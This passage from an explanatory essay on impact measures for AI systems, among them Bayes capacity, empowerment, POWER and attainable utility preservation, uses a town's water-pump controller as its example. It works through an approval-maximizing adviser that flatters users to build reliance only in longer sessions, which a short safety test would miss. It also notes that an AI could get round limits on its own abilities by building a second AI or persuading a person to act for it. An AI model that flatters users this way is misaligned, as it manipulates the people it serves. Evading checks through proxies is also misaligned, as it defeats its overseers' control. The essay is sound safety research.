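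This row is harder to fill in than the others. An engineer can impose a0 on a running system, but can study a town that never installed the controller only through old records or a model. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on measuring side effects, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that even "doing nothing" is poorly defined outside toy environments. The comparison also becomes less clear with time because, as Oberman notes, people's unassisted skill declines when they stop using it. After ten years, the waterworks staff might run the pumps by hand worse than they did before the controller was installed. Comparing the controller with today's staff would leave out that loss, but to use the staff of ten years ago instead, we would need to know how they would have handled today's network.

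### How finely to describe the world

The number of bits also depends on which differences the verifier records. In the pump example, the clinic's pressure has three values only because somebody chose to divide it that way. The table shows the Bayes capacity under other choices.

| What the verifier records | All four settings | Without a2 | Without a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, low or none | 0.66 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.57 bits |
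| Normal or not | 0.57 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Some water or none | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
| Enough detail to identify the setting | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

In the last row, the gauge is so sensitive that each setting leaves its own faint trace in the readings. Even a1, which does the clinic no harm, is then a full bit from the baseline. Nearly everything an AI does leaves its own trace at the level of atoms, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted coarser variables.

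Dividing the readings into "some water" and "none" gives the right answer: removing a3 takes the capacity to zero, and removing a2 leaves it unchanged. But whoever chose this division already knew that losing the water matters and low pressure doesn't, so the choice of categories reintroduces the harm function. Naiff and Goel argue that this is unavoidable, because a useful measure of impact has to account for which changes people care about.

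Merging categories never increases the capacity, so a verifier who is unsure which categories to use can choose the more detailed ones. A limit that holds for the sensitive gauge also holds for every coarser description of its readings. However, this limit will also rule out many harmless settings.

Comparing probabilities already leaves out chaotic effects that nobody can predict, as with the voter's breakfast. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, contrasted a butterfly that changes the next year's weather with a person who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Only the person has any influence when measured in bits, but steering the hurricane away from the city would count for just as many bits.

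### Influence that builds up

A limit on each output can also fail to limit the total. Oberman's model of an AI that only gives advice allows a calculation of how far the two can diverge. Each round has a payoff between 0 and 1, and each counts γ times as much as the one before, so the most that anyone can earn is 1/(1 − γ). In every round, the AI may shift the probabilities of what the person does and what happens next by a total variation distance of at most κ. Then

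total loss ≤ κ/(1 − γ)²

A shift of κ in one round can cause a loss of up to κ times the discounted total of the remaining rounds, which is κ/(1 − γ). Summing these losses over all rounds, with later ones discounted, divides by 1 − γ a second time.

With γ at 0.9, the most anyone can earn is 10. If κ is 0.05, so that each round goes differently at most one time in 20, the bound allows a loss of up to 5, half the maximum. The actual loss depends on whether damage lasts. If each night's pressure at the clinic had no effect on later nights, the loss would be at most 0.5. If the first failure were permanent, like a burst pipe that nobody could repair, the loss in Oberman's simplest example would be 3.1.

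The bound assumes that κ stays fixed, but Oberman's adviser can increase it by building reliance. Oberman proves that no guarantee based only on reliance measured at launch can rule out a nearly total loss, however long or short the deployment.

Checking every message doesn't solve this, because a message that recommends exactly what the person was going to do anyway has zero immediate influence but can still build reliance. The choice of variable also matters. In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard, worthwhile task and an easy alternative, and the surroundings stay the same whichever they pick. A measure of the AI's influence on the next state of the surroundings would be zero even if the AI made every choice. Oberman therefore measures the effect on the person's action and the next state together.

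The adviser's incentive to build reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose its reward is the user's approval, and approval rises with reliance. A flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now and, starting from zero reliance, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the later gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is enough to outweigh it. An adviser that maximizes approval therefore flatters the user in 16-round sessions but not in shorter ones, so a ten-round safety test would not detect the problem.

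Resetting the user's reliance after every 15 rounds would remove this incentive, but only if the reset returns reliance to zero. It may not, because people may remember the adviser even if it keeps no memory of them. The adviser would also still be able to build reliance between resets. If each message closed 5% of the remaining gap, reliance could reach 51% within a single session. Resets would also prevent the assistant from remembering earlier conversations, which the user would lose as a benefit.

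A fixed cap on reliance limits how much worse off a person can become by continuing from where they are now, but it doesn't undo harm that has already happened. If advice can push someone into a permanent bad state and they follow it 1% of the time, the chance that they are in that state passes 50% after 69 rounds. Nobody has found a rule for deploying such advisers that limits this accumulated damage, and Oberman lists finding one as an open problem.

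### Control over later choices

Empowerment measures what an agent can bring about by one chosen moment, so it can miss how much the agent controls along the way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) constructs two small worlds where an agent has equal empowerment at every horizon but more control in one than in the other. The same can happen with two towns. In the first, the controller chooses high or low pressure tonight, and that pressure continues tomorrow. In the second, it can choose again tomorrow, which gives it more control. Empowerment is still 1 bit in both towns, whether measured one night ahead or two, because it counts only the two pressures possible on the final night.

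The second controller can still produce four different two-night sequences, while the first can produce only two. Counting whole trajectories, as Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah do, gives 2 bits for the second town and 1 for the first. Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be repaired in roughly this way. In another of their examples, an agent's empowerment alternates depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the number of steps grows.

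They prefer a measure of their own, called POWER. It draws reward functions at random, works out the best average reward the agent could get under each, and averages the results. In a formula,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [best value from state s under R − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with only one possible future has a POWER of ½, a state that offers a choice of two permanent outcomes has ⅔, and one that offers three has ¾. Turner (2022) suggests in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that POWER is a better measure than empowerment.

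POWER's weakness is that it depends on how the random rewards are distributed. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the reward goes to a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER, so anyone who uses POWER as a limit has to defend a particular distribution of rewards. Oberman objects that POWER also mixes control with luck, because a state that gives high reward whatever the agent does will have a high score. Theorems about POWER are also the basis for a well-known argument that most goals would lead a capable AI to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges that argument's claim that power is useful for many different goals. That dispute is about whether AIs will seek power, so it doesn't show that POWER is a bad measure of control.

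POWER also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest counting only policies that the agent knows how to find. Shannon and Bayes capacity also count a password that would open a floodgate, even if the AI doesn't know it. This is arguably correct for a safety limit, because the AI may learn the password later.

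Turner's dissertation turns these ideas into a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The AI does its task but loses reward if its actions change, compared with doing nothing, how well it could achieve a set of other goals. In small grid worlds, the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the other goals were random. It also worked in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules create elaborate patterns.

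Krakovna's relative reachability is similar, but penalizes only lost options. In one of her test worlds, the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, and nobody can get it back out. The penalty is meant to make the agent push the box somewhere else. Her tests also show why such methods need a baseline. An agent rewarded only for keeping options open has a reason to knock a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt before a person can eat it, because eating the sushi removes every option that involves it.

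These penalties measure only what the AI itself can do. Naiff and Goel explain that an AI forbidden to increase its own abilities could build a second AI without that restriction, or persuade a person to act for it. Limits on a variable in the world, such as the clinic's pressure, do not have this gap. The pressure would change just as much if a second controller turned the pumps, so a complete channel to the clinic would include that effect.

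### What survives without value judgements

Zero is the only limit in bits that needs no correction for severity. If the Bayes capacity is zero and the town without the controller is one of the rows, the clinic is as well off as before under any harm function. In the pump example, this clears a1 without anyone having to decide how bad low pressure is.

When the measure is above zero, the argument for using bits is that a large value can warn of harm. Despite their two counterexamples, Amodei and colleagues think empowerment shows that a simple measure can capture a very general idea of influence. In tests by Newsome, McCamant and Song, large values did separate attacks from harmless inputs. But a low value is not reliable evidence of safety. For example, a warning threshold of half a bit would flag a2, at 0.57 bits, but not a3, at 0.14.

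Krakovna told AXRP that no impact measure is likely to be both useful and independent of values, a point she credits to the researcher Rohin Shah. In an example she attributes to Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss could be serious if the water is special in some way. Measured in bits, both spills are the same change, from a full bucket to an empty one.

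The corrections in this section mostly support her view. Choosing a harm function is a value judgment, and so is choosing between "normal or not" and "some water or none". A relevance gate depends on a reward, POWER depends on a distribution of rewards, and a discount factor sets how much the future matters. Only the ratio limit and the extra row for a town without the controller require no view about which outcomes are bad. Both still require someone to choose a baseline, and the ratio limit forbids nearly everything in a deterministic system.

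A limit on influence is still easier to write than a full account of what people want. Naiff and Goel observe that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, though not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, a designer can use the highest estimate, since an overestimate makes the system less useful but not less safe. Krakovna adds that an explicit penalty for impact would be easier to inspect than the same preferences mixed into a general reward.

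At the waterworks, the engineers could first rule out harm from every setting whose row matches the baseline. That would leave only a2 and a3, and to rank them the engineers would only need to judge whether a dry night is more than five times as bad as a night of low pressure. This requires the clinic's table. A verifier with only the junction's table would know that a2 and a3 both change something on the hill, but couldn't tell which to worry about.
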